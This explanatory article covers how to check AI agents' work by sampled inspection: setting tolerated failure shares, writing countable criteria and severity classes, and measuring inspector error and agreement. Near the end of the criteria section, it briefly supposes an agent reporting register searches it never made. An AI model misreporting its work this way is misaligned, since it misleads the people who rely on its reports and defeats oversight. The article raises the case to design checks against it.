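# Checking the quality of AI agents' work by periodic, sampled inspection

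## How sampled inspection of agent work is organised

Sampled inspection is a way of judging a large quantity of work by examining part of it. A buyer states what the work must achieve, decides what share of failures to tolerate, checks a random selection at intervals, and accepts or rejects the whole quantity on that basis. Manufacturers have inspected parts this way for about a century, and US government offices have used the method since around 1980 to supervise contractors who run buses or repair vehicles. It has become relevant to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, because they can produce reports, code changes and case files faster than anyone can read them.

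Suppose a company has an agent that writes 1,200 reports a month on the risk of buying from particular suppliers. Each report covers one supplier's finances, legal disputes and dependence on other firms, and ends in a rating. An expert needs an hour to check a report, so checking them all would take about eight people working full time. The company can tolerate at most 4% of the reports being unfit for use, or 48 a month. Hiring eight experts would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent, but if nobody checks any reports, the company cannot tell whether 48 or 400 of them are unfit.

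### From specification to consequence

The arrangement starts with an outcome-based specification, which defines the result the work must achieve and leaves the method to whoever does it. For the supplier reports, it might require that every rating follow from the evidence in the report and that every public insolvency filing be mentioned, but it would not list the databases to search. An output is one finished piece of work that an inspector can judge by itself, such as a single supplier report or a single code change by a coding agent. An output that fails the stated criteria is unfit. Buyers often sort errors into severity classes (minor, major, critical) that set how heavily each error counts, since a misspelt company name does less harm than a missed bankruptcy.

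The buyer then groups outputs into batches, which statisticians call lots. A batch is the outputs of one process over one period that the buyer accepts or rejects together. June's 1,200 reports would make one batch if one process produced them all. If the company switched half its suppliers to a different agent in mid-June, the two halves could have very different failure rates, and the average would describe neither. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a personal blog post from July 2026, likewise advises software teams to keep each workflow's code changes in a separate lot.

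The true share of unfit outputs in a batch is called p. Nobody knows p without checking every output, but the buyer can still set a limit for it. The acceptance quality limit, or AQL, is the worst average share of unfit outputs that the buyer will routinely tolerate. For the supplier reports, it is 4%. The buyer sets this number by judgement, based on what an unfit report costs the company when someone relies on it.

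The inspector decides whether an output is fit. It can be the human expert or an automated grader, which is a test suite or an AI model. Inspectors make two kinds of mistake. The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of fit outputs that an inspector rejects, and the miss rate, m, is the share of unfit outputs that an inspector passes. The two rates are defined separately because fit reports far outnumber unfit ones. With p at 4%, the batch holds 1,152 fit reports and 48 unfit ones. An inspector with an f of 5% who read the whole batch would reject about 58 fit reports, which is more than the total number of unfit ones.

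The inspector checks a random sample of, say, 80 reports and counts the unfit ones. The buyer accepts the batch if that count is no higher than a set limit, called the acceptance number. The count varies by chance from sample to sample. If a batch's p is exactly 4%, a sample of 80 will contain about three unfit reports on average, but some samples will contain none and others seven. For any plan, one can calculate the probability of accepting a batch and plot it against the batch's true p. This plot, called the plan's operating characteristic curve, shows how often a buyer using the plan will accept a bad batch or reject a good one.

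If a batch is rejected, the expert might have to read the other 1,120 reports, the agent might redo the work, or an outside vendor might lose part of its fee. The consequences of accepting a batch are easier to overlook. When p is 4%, 48 of the 1,200 reports are unfit, and if the sample turns up three of them, the other 45 go out to the people who use them. Checking 80 reports removes very few bad ones, but it lets the buyer judge whether the process that wrote all 1,200 is good enough to rely on.

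### Origins in factories and service contracts

The statistics behind sampled inspection come from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where engineers needed a way to judge telephone equipment that Western Electric was making in quantities too large to inspect piece by piece. tianpan.co dates this work to the 1920s, while CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, dates it to the 1930s and credits the Bell engineer Harold Dodge. The method spread during the Second World War, when the US military was buying ammunition and could not test every round because some of the tests destroyed them. The military published sampling tables as MIL-STD-105, revised the standard several times, and cancelled it in 1995 in favour of successors such as the civilian ANSI/ASQ Z1.4.

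A service is harder to sample than a crate of bullets because it has no ready-made lot to draw from. The US Office of Federal Procurement Policy's 1980 *A Guide for Writing and Administering Performance Statements of Work*, usually called Pamphlet 4, treats each occasion of service, such as a taxi's arrival, as a unit that either meets the standard or does not. For a bus service, the lot is the number of times the buses go round their routes in a day, multiplied by the number of days they run in the month. Once the occasions can be counted, the military tables apply to them as they do to bullets. The sample of 80 in the supplier example is the pamphlet's normal figure for a lot of 501 to 1,200.

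The pamphlet also argues for specifying results rather than procedures. If the government tells a contractor how to do the job, it takes on responsibility for whether that procedure works. If it specifies only the output and a quality standard, the contractor has to work out the procedure, and government inspectors examine it only when results fall short. The contractor is responsible for quality control, and the government does its own checking separately. This division is less clear for an agent. A company that runs its own agent probably wrote both the agent's instructions and the specification, so when a batch fails there may be no second party to hold responsible.

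The Office of Federal Procurement Policy added a condition to the quality limit, which its pamphlet calls by the older name "acceptable quality level". A limit of 4% allows for accidental failures, but it does not entitle the contractor to knowingly deliver defective service in 4% of cases. The contractor must still redo defective work where possible.

Evaluators who ran such schemes by hand drew their samples from printed tables of random numbers. The Air Force Logistics Management Center found that drawing up one month's inspection schedule took from four hours to four days, so it wrote a program to do it. An agent's reports are already in a numbered list, so choosing which ones to inspect now takes almost no time, but an expert still needs an hour to inspect each report.

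### Four ways to watch a contractor

The pamphlet's fourth chapter describes four sources of information, one of which is random sampling. The chapter is online as *The Surveillance Plan* at Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. Each source has a fairly close counterpart in checking agents' work.

Full records come from a management information system that logs every occasion of service. The Air Force had one that calculated each month what share of its vehicles was out of commission, and an evaluator could compare that share with the maximum in the contract. The pamphlet warns that if the contractor maintains the system, someone should check the data going in. For the supplier reports, a log could show how long each report took, how many documents it cites and whether it has a rating, but not whether the rating is sound. Someone should also check the data going into this log, since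 the agent may be what fills it in.

Random samples were the most common method, and the preferred one where no good records existed. Evaluators were to use checklists sparingly, for duties that came up too rarely to sample, such as a contractor's monthly task. If the agent also writes a monthly summary for the company's board, that summary belongs on a checklist.

Complaints came last. The pamphlet's sample complaint form describes an officer who called for a tow truck in January 1979 and waited three hours, although the contract promised one within an hour. Such complaints could support a finding of poor service. But because people who complain are not a random sample of those who received the service, evaluators could not count complaints as random observations, and the government seldom rejected a service or docked payment on complaints alone.

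Later guides kept most of this and added to it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *A Guide to Best Practices for Performance-Based Service Contracting* (1998) still had a chapter on surveillance, though the government has since rescinded both that guide and the pamphlet. State manuals have similar lists. The list in *Quality assurance surveillance plan (QASP)*, part of the buying manual of Virginia's state technology agency (VITA), includes full inspection of every deliverable. VITA considers this too expensive in most cases and reserves it for infrequent tasks, small quantities of very important work, and written deliverables under strict legal, safety or security requirements.

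VITA's list also includes "periodic inspection", which it uses narrowly as another name for planned sampling. The agency selects particular outputs and evaluates them thoroughly, on a daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly or unscheduled basis. The results hold only for the work inspected. If the supplier-risk expert reads the 20 reports on the company's largest suppliers every month and finds two unfit, she cannot conclude that 10% of all the reports are unfit. Periodic inspection can also mean checking at intervals while people release or use work between checks, and this wider sense is more useful for agents. It allows the selection to be random, in which case the results extend to the whole batch.

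Random sampling seems a better way to check supplier reports than waiting for complaints, although VITA's advice, read literally, favours complaints. VITA recommends random sampling for large quantities of repetitive work with objective, measurable qualities, and complaints for services provided in quantity whose quality is highly subjective. Supplier reports are produced in quantity, and their quality is largely a matter of judgement. But complaints depend on the customer noticing the fault, as a passenger does when a taxi is late. A purchasing manager whose report leaves out a bankruptcy will probably not notice the gap until the supplier stops delivering. The company therefore needs to sample the reports and to have criteria that turn judgements of their quality into results it can count.

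### How people check agent work now

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% (about 23 people) named human checks, 52% an AI model acting as grader, and 42% fixed rules, with multiple answers allowed. The researchers think their respondents lean toward their own professional networks. The figures show which methods fairly engaged teams were using in late 2025, but they are too limited to support a claim about the industry.

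Much of that human checking covers every output rather than a sample. In the interviews, an expert often had to approve each action the agent proposed before it was carried out. This works while outputs are few. Two of the 20 teams do something closer to the factory method. An AI grader scores its confidence in each response, and an expert reviews the low-confidence cases and a random share of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams automates the paperwork that clinicians need for insurance approvals, where mistakes otherwise come to light late, as financial losses or delays for patients. Without the random share, the teams would not find out how often the grader is confident and wrong. Pan and colleagues describe this checking as ongoing validation, which is looser than a rule for rejecting a batch.

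Code is the only kind of agent work that outsiders can study on a large scale, because so much of it passes through GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss software. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone to merge it into a project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with some popularity and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Only other agents reviewed a further 23%, and a human visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16% or so.

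tianpan.co cites the 61% as a sign that most teams have no real review policy. It is weaker evidence than it looks. As Duma and colleagues point out, a project's maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and their method has to treat every change without comments as unreviewed. Missing comments do not prove missing review. Projects also differ enormously. In the projects for which the dataset holds both agent-written and human-written changes, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, against 35% of the humans', and people visibly took part in about 30% of each. Taking those projects out of the total leaves a remainder in which roughly 74% of agent changes had no recorded review. So the headline figure probably reflects which projects use agents heavily, more than any habit of giving agents an easier time.

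Visible participation can also mislead in the other direction. In the projects with both human and agent authors, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, such as to fix something or rerun the tests. Such commands made up less than 2% of the human comments on human-written changes.

A second count is more encouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined merged changes in the full histories of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. The share of agent-written changes merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, while the share for human-written changes stayed near 14%. Whether this means that oversight has recovered depends on who counts as a reviewer. Averaged over projects, the only human in the discussion was the change's own author in 40% of agent-written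 changes and 21.5% of human-written ones. For an agent-written change, that author is in practice the person who set the agent to work, who could be seen as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as someone using a tool and reviewing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible, and they note that their data cannot show review that took place outside GitHub.

Public projects offer little evidence of what happens when the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a software company's internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI tools to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average active developer wrote 21.2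 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The number of contributors also rose, so total volume grew by a factor of 3.1. The pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

As a result, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without any comment held steady at around half. This matters for the GitHub counts, because treating changes without comments as unreviewed would have misclassified about half the changes at this company. However, an approval without a comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all.

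The company merged and reverted changes at roughly the same rates as before. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that neither rate measures undetected defects, incidents, or hard-to-maintain code. They also regard the firm, which had no limits on spending, as a near-best case for AI tools, so its doubling of output is better read as an upper bound than as an average.

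A random sample of 80 reports out of 1,200, which is under 7%, may be more useful for estimating p than the company's human review of 68% of changes. The random sample supports an inference about all 1,200 reports, within a margin the buyer can calculate, as long as the inspector can tell a fit report from an unfit one. The company did not choose at random which changes a person saw, and late in the period it began routing some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so nobody can safely infer the condition of the remaining 32% from the changes that people read.

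## Writing criteria for good work that an inspector can count

The phrase "a good report" doesn't help the expert much when she has to judge whether each of 80 supplier reports is fit for use, and apply the same standard next month. One expert may care most about the finances, and another about whether a purchasing manager can follow the reasoning.

### From "a good report" to a performance table

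The company can start from the decision that the report serves. A purchasing manager reads it before signing a contract, so it must tell her about anything likely to make the supplier fail. That requirement is too broad to inspect, so the next step is to find features that someone can look up, such as which insolvency filings the report mentions. Each feature then needs a standard that a single report either meets or misses, and a way to check whether the report meets it.

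| Required result | Feature to inspect | Standard for one report | How the expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager learns of any insolvency | Insolvency filings mentioned | Every filing in the public register appears | Searches the register herself |
| The manager can rely on the figures | Revenue, profit and debt | Each figure matches the supplier's accounts for the stated year | Opens the accounts |
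| The manager knows whom the supplier depends on | Customers and subcontractors named | Every firm behind more than 20% of sales or purchases appears, if the accounts disclose it | Reads the notes to the accounts |
| The rating follows from the evidence | Rating on a five-step scale | Within one step of the expert's own rating | Rates the supplier before seeing the agent's rating |

The rating is the hardest of these to inspect because it is a judgement, and the expert has to use her own judgement to check it. But each check results in a match or a mismatch, which she can count.

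The last step is to set the tolerated share of failures, here 4%. This limit has to apply to whole reports. If the company allowed 4% of reports to fail each row of the table, and the failures fell on different reports, 16% of the batch, or 192 reports a month, could be unfit.

US government buyers put such tables into a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how they will check a contractor's work. 18F's *Sample Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan (QASP)* is a short example for software contracts. 18F was a US government technology team, and current and former federal employees now publish its guides on an unofficial site. Under the plan's seven-row table, automated tests must cover at least 90% of the code. An automated scanner and a manual test must both find no errors under a published web accessibility standard. The software must build and deploy with a single command in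 a live demonstration.

The "acceptable quality level" column in 18F's table gives the pass mark for each delivery, whereas the government's 1980 pamphlet used that term for the tolerated share of failures. The 90% for tests in 18F's table means that the tests must cover 90% of the code in every delivery, not that one delivery in ten may fail. The table has no column for a tolerated share of failures, which is reasonable for a vendor who delivers every few weeks, because the buyer can inspect every delivery. A company that receives 1,200 reports a month needs both a pass mark for each report and a tolerated share of failures.

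### What US federal rules require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US federal purchasing, has a similar requirement. Under Part 37 of the rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must use performance-based methods for most services "to the maximum extent practicable". The work statement must describe the outcome, not the method or the expected amount of effort. Where practicable, it must also contain "meaningful and measurable performance standards".

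A vendor may propose these standards. The agency must then judge whether they meet its needs, choose ways to assess performance against them, and write both into the contract. This check seems especially important for AI agents, because a vendor usually knows much better than the buyer what its agent does well and has a reason to propose standards the agent already meets.

Part 37 also gives first preference to performance-based contracts at a firm fixed price, and according to a FAR Council memorandum, an executive order of April 2026 makes fixed prices the default. Under a fixed price, the buyer pays as much for a careless job as for a careful one unless the contract defines careless work.

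Under the inspection rules in Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies should prepare the surveillance plan together with the work statement, and list in it all the work that needs checking and the method for each part. For commercial services, which would probably include an agent on general sale, the government must rely on the vendor to inspect the work before delivery. No contract may stop the government from inspecting it as well. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul*, virtually all agencies had adopted the rewritten text before formal rulemaking began in June 2026, but the proposed rules go further, so the wording may still change.

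### Four ways to score a judgement

Federal rules do not specify how to measure qualities that depend on opinion. Suppose the expert has two reports of 1,000 words each. The first reads well and is accurate, except that it misses the supplier's bankruptcy filing. The second has a sound rating, but two of its figures come from the wrong year and it has six spelling mistakes. Most purchasing managers would prefer the second.

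The simplest method is a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether every figure matches its source. Inspectors can answer these quickly, and the agent's developers can see from the answers what to fix. But a plain list gives every question equal weight. With ten questions, a report that misses a bankruptcy might fail only one, while a report with a wrong figure and a spelling mistake fails two, so the report that missed the bankruptcy would score higher. If a report has to pass all ten, a misspelt name fails it just as a missed bankruptcy does.

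A rubric with points allows for partial success, so it suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how well a report explains its rating. The company might give up to 30 points for the finances, 30 for legal matters, 20 for dependence on other firms and 20 for clarity. But points earned in one category make up for points lost in another. If the bankruptcy report loses 15 points under legal matters and nothing elsewhere, it scores 85 and would pass at any likely pass mark. A rubric also needs a description of what earns 10 points and what earns 15, or the total will depend heavily on who marks the report.

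In a blind comparison, the inspector reads the agent's report and a human analyst's report on the same supplier, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI models' work with professionals' work in this way. The inspector can consider everything she notices, including qualities nobody thought to write down.

However, the method needs a human-written report for every supplier in the sample, and it doesn't measure the right quantity for deciding whether to accept a batch. An agent that wins half its comparisons is about as good as the analyst, but both may be missing bankruptcies. The choice of reference also matters. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had experts judge AI translations from ancient Greek without a reference text, partly because any one reference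 may represent only one of several defensible readings.

The remaining method, penalty points by severity class, is the one that translators have developed in most detail. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for evaluating translations, the inspector gives each error a type, such as omission or mistranslation, and a severity. A minor error usually costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. ISO's *Translation services* (2023), the final draft of the international standard ISO 5060:2024, has the same structure. The evaluator adds up the penalty points, relates them to the length of the text, and compares the result with a threshold. Zainaldin and colleagues turn the points into a score out of 100:

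score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

If the wrong-year figures are major errors and the spelling mistakes minor ones, the untidy report has 2 × 5 + 6 × 1 = 16 penalty points. Its score is 100 × (1 − 16/1000) = 98.4. The bankruptcy report has one critical error and scores 97.5. Penalty scoring therefore ranks the two reports correctly, but their scores differ by less than one point and both look excellent.

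### How a critical error hides in a high score

A report with 26 spelling mistakes and no other faults would score 97.4, slightly lower than the one that misses a bankruptcy. With a pass mark of 95, a 1,000-word report can have 50 penalty points and still pass, so it can contain two critical errors.

This problem is worse in longer reports, because the formula divides by the number of words. In a 4,000-word report, one critical error lowers the score by about 0.6 points instead of 2.5. Dividing by length makes sense for spelling mistakes, since readers mind them more when they come close together, but much less sense for a missed bankruptcy, which does the same harm in a report of any length. The company could give critical errors more weight, but at that pass mark the weight would have to exceed 50 for one error to fail a 1,000-word report, and 200 for a 4,000-word report.

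It is simpler to fail any output that contains a critical error, whatever its score. ISO's definitions of translation errors support this rule. A minor error does not prevent a translation from fulfilling its purpose, a major error can, and a critical error does. A report with a critical error is likewise unfit for its purpose, however high the rest of it scores.

Zainaldin and colleagues applied both rules to the same set of translations. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each translated 20 passages from two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Scholars had already translated one work, on medical theory, into English, but not the other, a book of drug recipes. At least two experts marked the errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then met to settle their differences. A score of 95 or more counted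 as a high pass, and a score from 87 up to 95 as a low pass. The researchers chose these cutoffs partly by looking at how the scores fell, so they may not carry over to other texts.

On scores alone, 48 of the 60 translations passed. When the researchers also failed every translation with a critical error, 39 passed. Nearly one in five of the translations that passed on score therefore contained an error that, under the stricter standard, made the whole passage untrustworthy. This standard raised the share of unfit work from 20% to 35%, although the translations and the marked errors were the same.

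All nine of these translations were low passes, so requiring a score of 95 would have excluded them, but it would probably not solve the problem for longer texts. In any text under 500 words, a single critical error lowers the score by more than 5 points and so rules out a high pass. The translations were presumably that short, since Galen's passages were only about 215 words long in Greek. A 1,000-word supplier report could contain a critical error and still get a high pass.

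Average scores were even less informative. Three passages in the recipe book gave the models particular trouble. Without them, its translations averaged only 2.1 points less than those of the theoretical work, so a buyer who looked only at averages would have thought the models almost equally reliable on both. But when a critical error meant failure, 62% of these remaining recipe translations passed, against 87% for the theoretical work.

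Zainaldin and colleagues consider the strict rule appropriate for readers who cannot check a translation against the Greek. They think the plain score may be better for experts, who can spot and correct an isolated error. Purchasing managers are more like the readers who don't know Greek. They use the report because they have not searched the insolvency register themselves, so the strict rule suits them better.

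### Where the limits come from

Penalty scoring still needs a pass mark, and the batch needs a tolerated share of failures. In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026), the people who depend on an AI system set these limits before anyone measures its performance. The researchers tried this on two systems already in use at companies.

One system estimates the free space on the decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. An expert worked out a range of acceptable answers for each photograph, and the company required the system's answer to fall within the range at least 70% of the time. Like the supplier specification, this sets a standard for each output and a limit on how many outputs may miss it. The system was right on 35 of 42 photographs, or 83%. With so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 71% to 93%, so its lower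 end was just above the required 70%. The other system detects card fraud. Its owners required it to catch at least 98% of frauds, and it caught 99.1%.

Albertini and colleagues summarise each result in a capability index, which is the distance from the average to the limit divided by the distance from the average to the lower end of the confidence interval. An index above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the limit, and the deck system scored 1.12. A larger sample narrows the interval and raises the index even if the system has not improved, so the index mainly measures how sure the company can be that the system meets its limit. The fraud system's index of 1.98 is doubtful, because the published interval is nearly three times as wide as the usual formula gives for 9,033 frauds.

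The researchers then interviewed four AI practitioners, two of whom had worked on the systems in the study. All four agreed that setting limits this way was suitable, though two agreed only partly. One doubted that it would work for "problems that are too abstract", where even the people who depend on the system may not know what threshold they want. This doubt applies more to supplier reports than to either system, because an expert can check an estimate of deck space against a range, and a fraud alert against what turned out to be fraud.

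A company in that position might find it easier to start with a dollar figure. Suppose its managers have no view on whether 4% is the right limit, but would pay about $500 to avoid one unfit report. A 4% limit then means accepting up to $24,000 of harm a month, which they can compare with the cost of a better agent or more checking.

### A three-class specification for the supplier reports

The company also has to decide what "critical" means, since the definitions differ. Part 46 of the FAR defines a critical fault as one likely to create hazardous conditions or prevent a vital agency mission. A missed bankruptcy would often be only a major fault by that definition, although agencies ordinarily reject work with major faults too. ISO's definition suits the supplier reports better because it depends on what the work is for.

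| Severity class | Meaning for a supplier report | Examples | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would lead the manager to a wrong decision | Missed insolvency filing; accounts of the wrong company; rating two or more steps from the expert's | Unfit, whatever else it contains |
| Major | Could mislead the manager on a point of substance | Debt figure from the wrong year; important customer left out | 5 penalty points |
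| Minor | Would not affect the decision | Misspelt name; broken link | 1 penalty point |

A report is unfit if it has any critical error, or if its major and minor errors add up to 10 points or more. The company does not divide the points by the report's length, because the manager relies on the report as a whole. At most 4% of a month's reports may be unfit.

This is much stricter than the pass mark in the Galen study. A 1,000-word report could contain ten major errors and still score 95. That may be tolerable for someone who wants the main claims of an ancient text, but it is far too many errors for someone about to sign a contract. The untidy report, with its 16 points, scores 98.4 but is unfit under the new rule.

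Suppose the expert reads 80 reports. Two miss an insolvency filing, one has two debt figures from the wrong year, and thirty others have a few spelling mistakes each. The first three reports are unfit, which is 3.75% of the sample. The thirty with spelling mistakes are fit, but the agent's developers may still want to know about the mistakes.

If the agent misspells the same name twelve times, the expert could count one error or twelve, and twelve would make the report unfit. ISO's draft doesn't specify whether repeated errors earn further penalty points, so the company should choose a rule in advance and write it down. It can also test the 10-point limit on old reports that the expert has already sorted into fit and unfit. If many of the reports she considered fit fail the test, the limit is too strict.

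The company may also want a separate limit for critical errors, since a 4% limit would allow all 48 unfit reports to miss a bankruptcy. It might allow critical errors in 0.5% of reports, or six a month. At that rate, a sample of 80 would contain 0.4 such reports on average, too few to show whether the agent is keeping to the limit.

### What the count leaves out

One objection to countable criteria is that people will write them for whatever is easy to count and forget the rest. The last row of 18F's plan offers some support for this objection. It covers user research, which finds out whether people can use the software. The vendor must test with users at regular intervals and supply the resulting documents at the end of every applicable work cycle. An inspector can easily check that the documents exist, but a vendor could hold the sessions, file the notes, change nothing and probably still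 pass. Although the table includes user research, the inspector mostly checks for evidence that it took place.

The Galen study left style out of its criteria because its purpose was to test whether the translations conveyed Galen's ideas. It also had no category for hallucination, where a model invents content, because the researchers found the term too vague to apply consistently. Each invention still counted as an error because it was also a wrong term or a false statement. So inspectors can leave a quality off the list of criteria and still catch most of the errors it would have covered.

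An inspector can count verdicts as well as easily measured features, which the objection also overlooks. After checking a report against the specification, the expert could say whether she would give it to a purchasing manager. If she keeps saying no to reports that meet every written standard, the standards are missing something, and her reasons will suggest what it is. The company should probably not reject a vendor's work on that answer alone. Part 46 of the FAR requires a notice of rejection to give reasons, and a vendor can do little with the complaint that a report doesn't feel right.

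Some faults are visible only across many reports. An agent that rates every supplier 3 out of 5 would be within one step of the expert whenever her rating was 2, 3 or 4. Most of its reports could therefore meet the standard for ratings, even though the ratings would be useless for choosing between suppliers. An inspector reading one report at a time would probably miss this, but a tally of the month's 1,200 ratings would reveal it.

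Other faults lie in how the agent did the work and may not show in the finished report. Part 46 calls items complex when their quality is "not wholly visible in the end item", so that buyers have to establish it through measurements and tests along the way. Suppose the agent writes "no insolvency filings found" in every report without ever searching the register. If 2% of suppliers have a filing, 1,176 of the 1,200 reports will be correct on this point by luck. The other 24 will be unfit, but the batch will still be within the 4% limit if the agent makes no other serious errors.

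The company could require each report to list the registers searched and the date of each search. This departs a little from the principle of specifying only the result, but it lets an inspector count missing searches. The company would need to check the list against the agent's activity log, since an agent could meet the requirement by listing searches it never made.

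## How reliably human experts judge a single piece of work

Even with a clear specification and an honest search log, the expert must still judge each report. She can reject a fit report or pass an unfit one, and both mistakes distort the company's estimate of the share of reports that are unfit.

### What the expert's mistakes do to the count

Unfit reports make up a share p of the batch. The expert catches all of them except the share m, so they contribute p(1 − m) to her rejections. Fit reports make up the remaining 1 − p, and she wrongly rejects a share f of those, which adds (1 − p)f. On average, then:

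reported share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an expert wrongly rejects 5% of fit reports and misses 20% of unfit ones. If an agent just meets the limit of 4% unfit reports, the expert would reject 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%, of its reports, which is twice the true share of unfit ones.

Even a flawless agent would seem to exceed the limit, because she would still reject 5% of its reports. Her count would also understate changes in p. If p doubled from 4% to 8%, the share she rejects would rise only from 8% to 11%.

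The two mistakes can also cancel out. If f is 1%, m is 24% and p is 4%, the reported share is also exactly 4%, even though she misses nearly a quarter of the unfit reports and nearly a quarter of her rejections are wrong. The company would have the right number of unfit reports but would misidentify some of them, which is a problem if it sends the rejected reports back for repair.

To measure f and m, the company has to know which reports really are unfit. It can't learn that from the expert's own verdicts, so the usual first step is to have a second expert read the same reports.

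### Why two experts disagree

Suppose the second expert rejects a report that the first one passed. The first may have been careless and overlooked an insolvency filing. Or both may have seen a filing that a court later dismissed, and disagree about whether the specification's "every filing" includes it. Or they may agree on the facts and the wording but differ in taste, or professional judgement. One might rate the supplier 2 and the other 4 because one of them worries more about a firm with a single large customer.

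The company can often find out why two experts disagree by showing each the other's notes. An expert who overlooked a filing will probably change her mind at once. If the experts disagree about what a word in the specification means, somebody needs to rewrite the specification. If both stand by their ratings even after seeing the notes and a clearer specification, further training may only teach one of them to imitate the other.

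It also helps to give an expert the same reports again a few weeks later, once she has forgotten them. She should reach the same verdicts if they reflect a settled taste, but some will change if she was careless.

### Agreement that chance would produce

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of reports on which two experts reach the same verdict. It can be misleading when most reports are fit. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 items, which could be supplier reports:

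| | Second expert passes | Second expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First expert passes | 85 | 5 |
| First expert rejects | 5 | 5 |

The experts agree on 90 of the 100 reports. But each of them passes 90% of the reports, so if they had given verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have passed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both rejected 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

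kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Of the 15 reports in the same table that at least one expert rejected, both experts rejected only 5.

Kappa also exposes an inspector who passes reports without reading them. If one expert passes everything and the other rejects 4 reports in 100, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is 0. If both pass everything, they agree 100% of the time, but chance agreement is also 100%, so kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). Jarmak uses this second case to show that perfect agreement can be uninformative.

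However, kappa depends on how many reports are unfit as well as on how good the experts are. Suppose two experts each have an f of 5% and an m of 20% and make their mistakes independently. When 4% of the reports are unfit, they agree on 90% of all reports and have a kappa of 0.29. If half the reports were unfit, they would agree on only 79%, but their kappa would rise to 0.58. A company that compares kappa from month to month could easily mistake a change in the agent for a change in its experts. Keeping all four counts from the table is safer.

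### Experts comparing finished work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how much experts agree. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and purchasing, and 220 of the tasks are public. Professionals built each task from real work, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet. The public tasks take a professional almost seven hours on average.

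To grade the open tasks, experts from the same occupation received the request, the reference files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their choice in writing. Each AI model did every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, more than a quarter of the time it took to do the work. By that standard, an hour to check a supplier report seems reasonable.

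Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, after the researchers excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably. Both figures include partial agreement. The researchers scored a win for the AI model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement.

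Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. We can roughly estimate each expert's accuracy by assuming that every comparison had a right answer, nobody declared a tie, and each expert independently found the right answer with the same probability. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. On the same assumptions, the automated grader was right about 74% of the time, so the 5-point gap in agreement could correspond to an 8-point gap in accuracy.

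Agreement was highest for the weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell from a professional's. Chance may also partly explain the pattern. GPT-4o's work beat the human's in only 12.5% of comparisons, and two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time, without reading anything, would agree in 78% of comparisons. Either way, the company should expect its experts to disagree more as its agent improves, because more of the reports will be close calls.

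The researchers also asked other experts to rate the cases where GPT-5's work had lost to the human's. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. Losing a comparison is therefore poor evidence that work is unfit for use.

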